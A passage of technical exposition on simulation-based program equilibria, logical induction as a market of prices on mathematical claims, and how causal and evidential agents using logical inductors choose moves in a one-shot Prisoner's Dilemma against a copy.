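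The method fails with three players if each program simulates both of the others, because every run that doesn't stop starts two more. With ε = 0.01, the number of runs almost doubles at each level, and the process has only about a 1% chance of ever ending. The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) instead pass on a sequence of random numbers that limits the depth of the simulation. The paper also connects simulation with repeated games, treating each level as a round. The FairBot in effect plays tit-for-tat, since it starts by cooperating and then copies the move from the level below.

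In Matching Pennies, simulation can come close to the oracle's result. Suppose each program plays heads with probability 0.01, and otherwise simulates its opponent and plays the move that wins against the simulated one. Let m and n be the probabilities that the Matcher and the Mismatcher play heads. Then m = 0.01 + 0.99n and n = 0.01 + 0.99(1 − m), so m is about 0.505 and n about 0.500, while the oracle makes both exactly 0.5. But this agreement depends on the payoffs. If the Matcher gets only 0.5 for matching on tails, the equilibrium requires the Mismatcher to play heads a third of the time. These programs would still play heads about half the time, because they respond to a single simulated move and never compare expected utilities.

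### Prices for mathematical claims

Programs that simulate or search for proofs still have to finish a calculation before they know the answer. Logical induction gives a reasoner probabilities to use in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. The reasoner changes its prices every day as it proves more claims. It is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy computable in polynomial time makes unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

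Suppose the reasoner considers a new claim every day about whether some distant digit of pi is a 7, and prices each share at 50 cents. If only a tenth of the claims turn out to be true, a trader who sells one share of each gains 40 cents per claim on average. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for old claims to be settled before it sells more shares. The trader's profits would then grow without limit, so a logical inductor must learn to lower its prices towards 10 cents. It can do this long before it can calculate the digits.

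A logical inductor also has prices for claims about itself. For example, each day there is a claim that its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the price stayed well below 50 cents day after day, the claims would be true and traders could profit by buying, and if it stayed well above, they could profit by selling. The price therefore has to approach 50 cents. Traders can't exploit tiny differences around 50 cents, because the definition requires their orders to change gradually with the price. The liar also comes out as a fair coin under a reflective oracle. Both constructions use a fixed point, but a logical inductor needs only an approximate one, which a program can compute.

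Logical inductors are computable, but their guarantees are weaker. Kusum compares their calibration with that of the reflective Solomonoff predictor, whose average errors converge to zero. For a logical inductor, the corresponding theorem shows only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and it may grow again in between. Convergence requires feedback about earlier claims. The reflective predictor always has this feedback because it sees each bit before it forecasts the next, but a mathematical claim, by contrast, may take years to settle. The criterion for logical inductors also allows any finite number of bad probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a good answer by a deadline. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents the method as a first step towards modelling rational behaviour in reasoners that have limited powers of deduction and must think about themselves.

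Logical induction provides probabilities but no rule for choosing an action, so an agent's move in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma depends on its decision theory. A causal agent treats the probability that its copy cooperates as fixed, so it defects, as it does with a reflective oracle. An evidential agent can choose differently under the two methods. Calls to an ordinary reflective oracle are independent, so the agent's move is no evidence about its copy's. But if the agent and its copy are the same deterministic program with the same input, there is a short proof that they make the same move. The prices of "the agent cooperates" and "the copy cooperates" must then converge, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying the cheaper share and selling the more expensive one. If the agent also accounts for the link between the two claims, it expects about 0.7 from cooperating and 0.3 from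 defecting, so it cooperates.

However, this reasoning becomes unreliable if the agent has come to expect that it will defect. Suppose the price of "the agent cooperates" has fallen to 0.001, and the price of "both cooperate" is 0.0002 when it should also be 0.001. The agent then calculates that if it cooperates, its copy will cooperate with probability 0.2, which makes cooperation worth only 0.14. It defects because of a pricing error of 0.0008, and since it never cooperates, it doesn't see the result that would correct the error.
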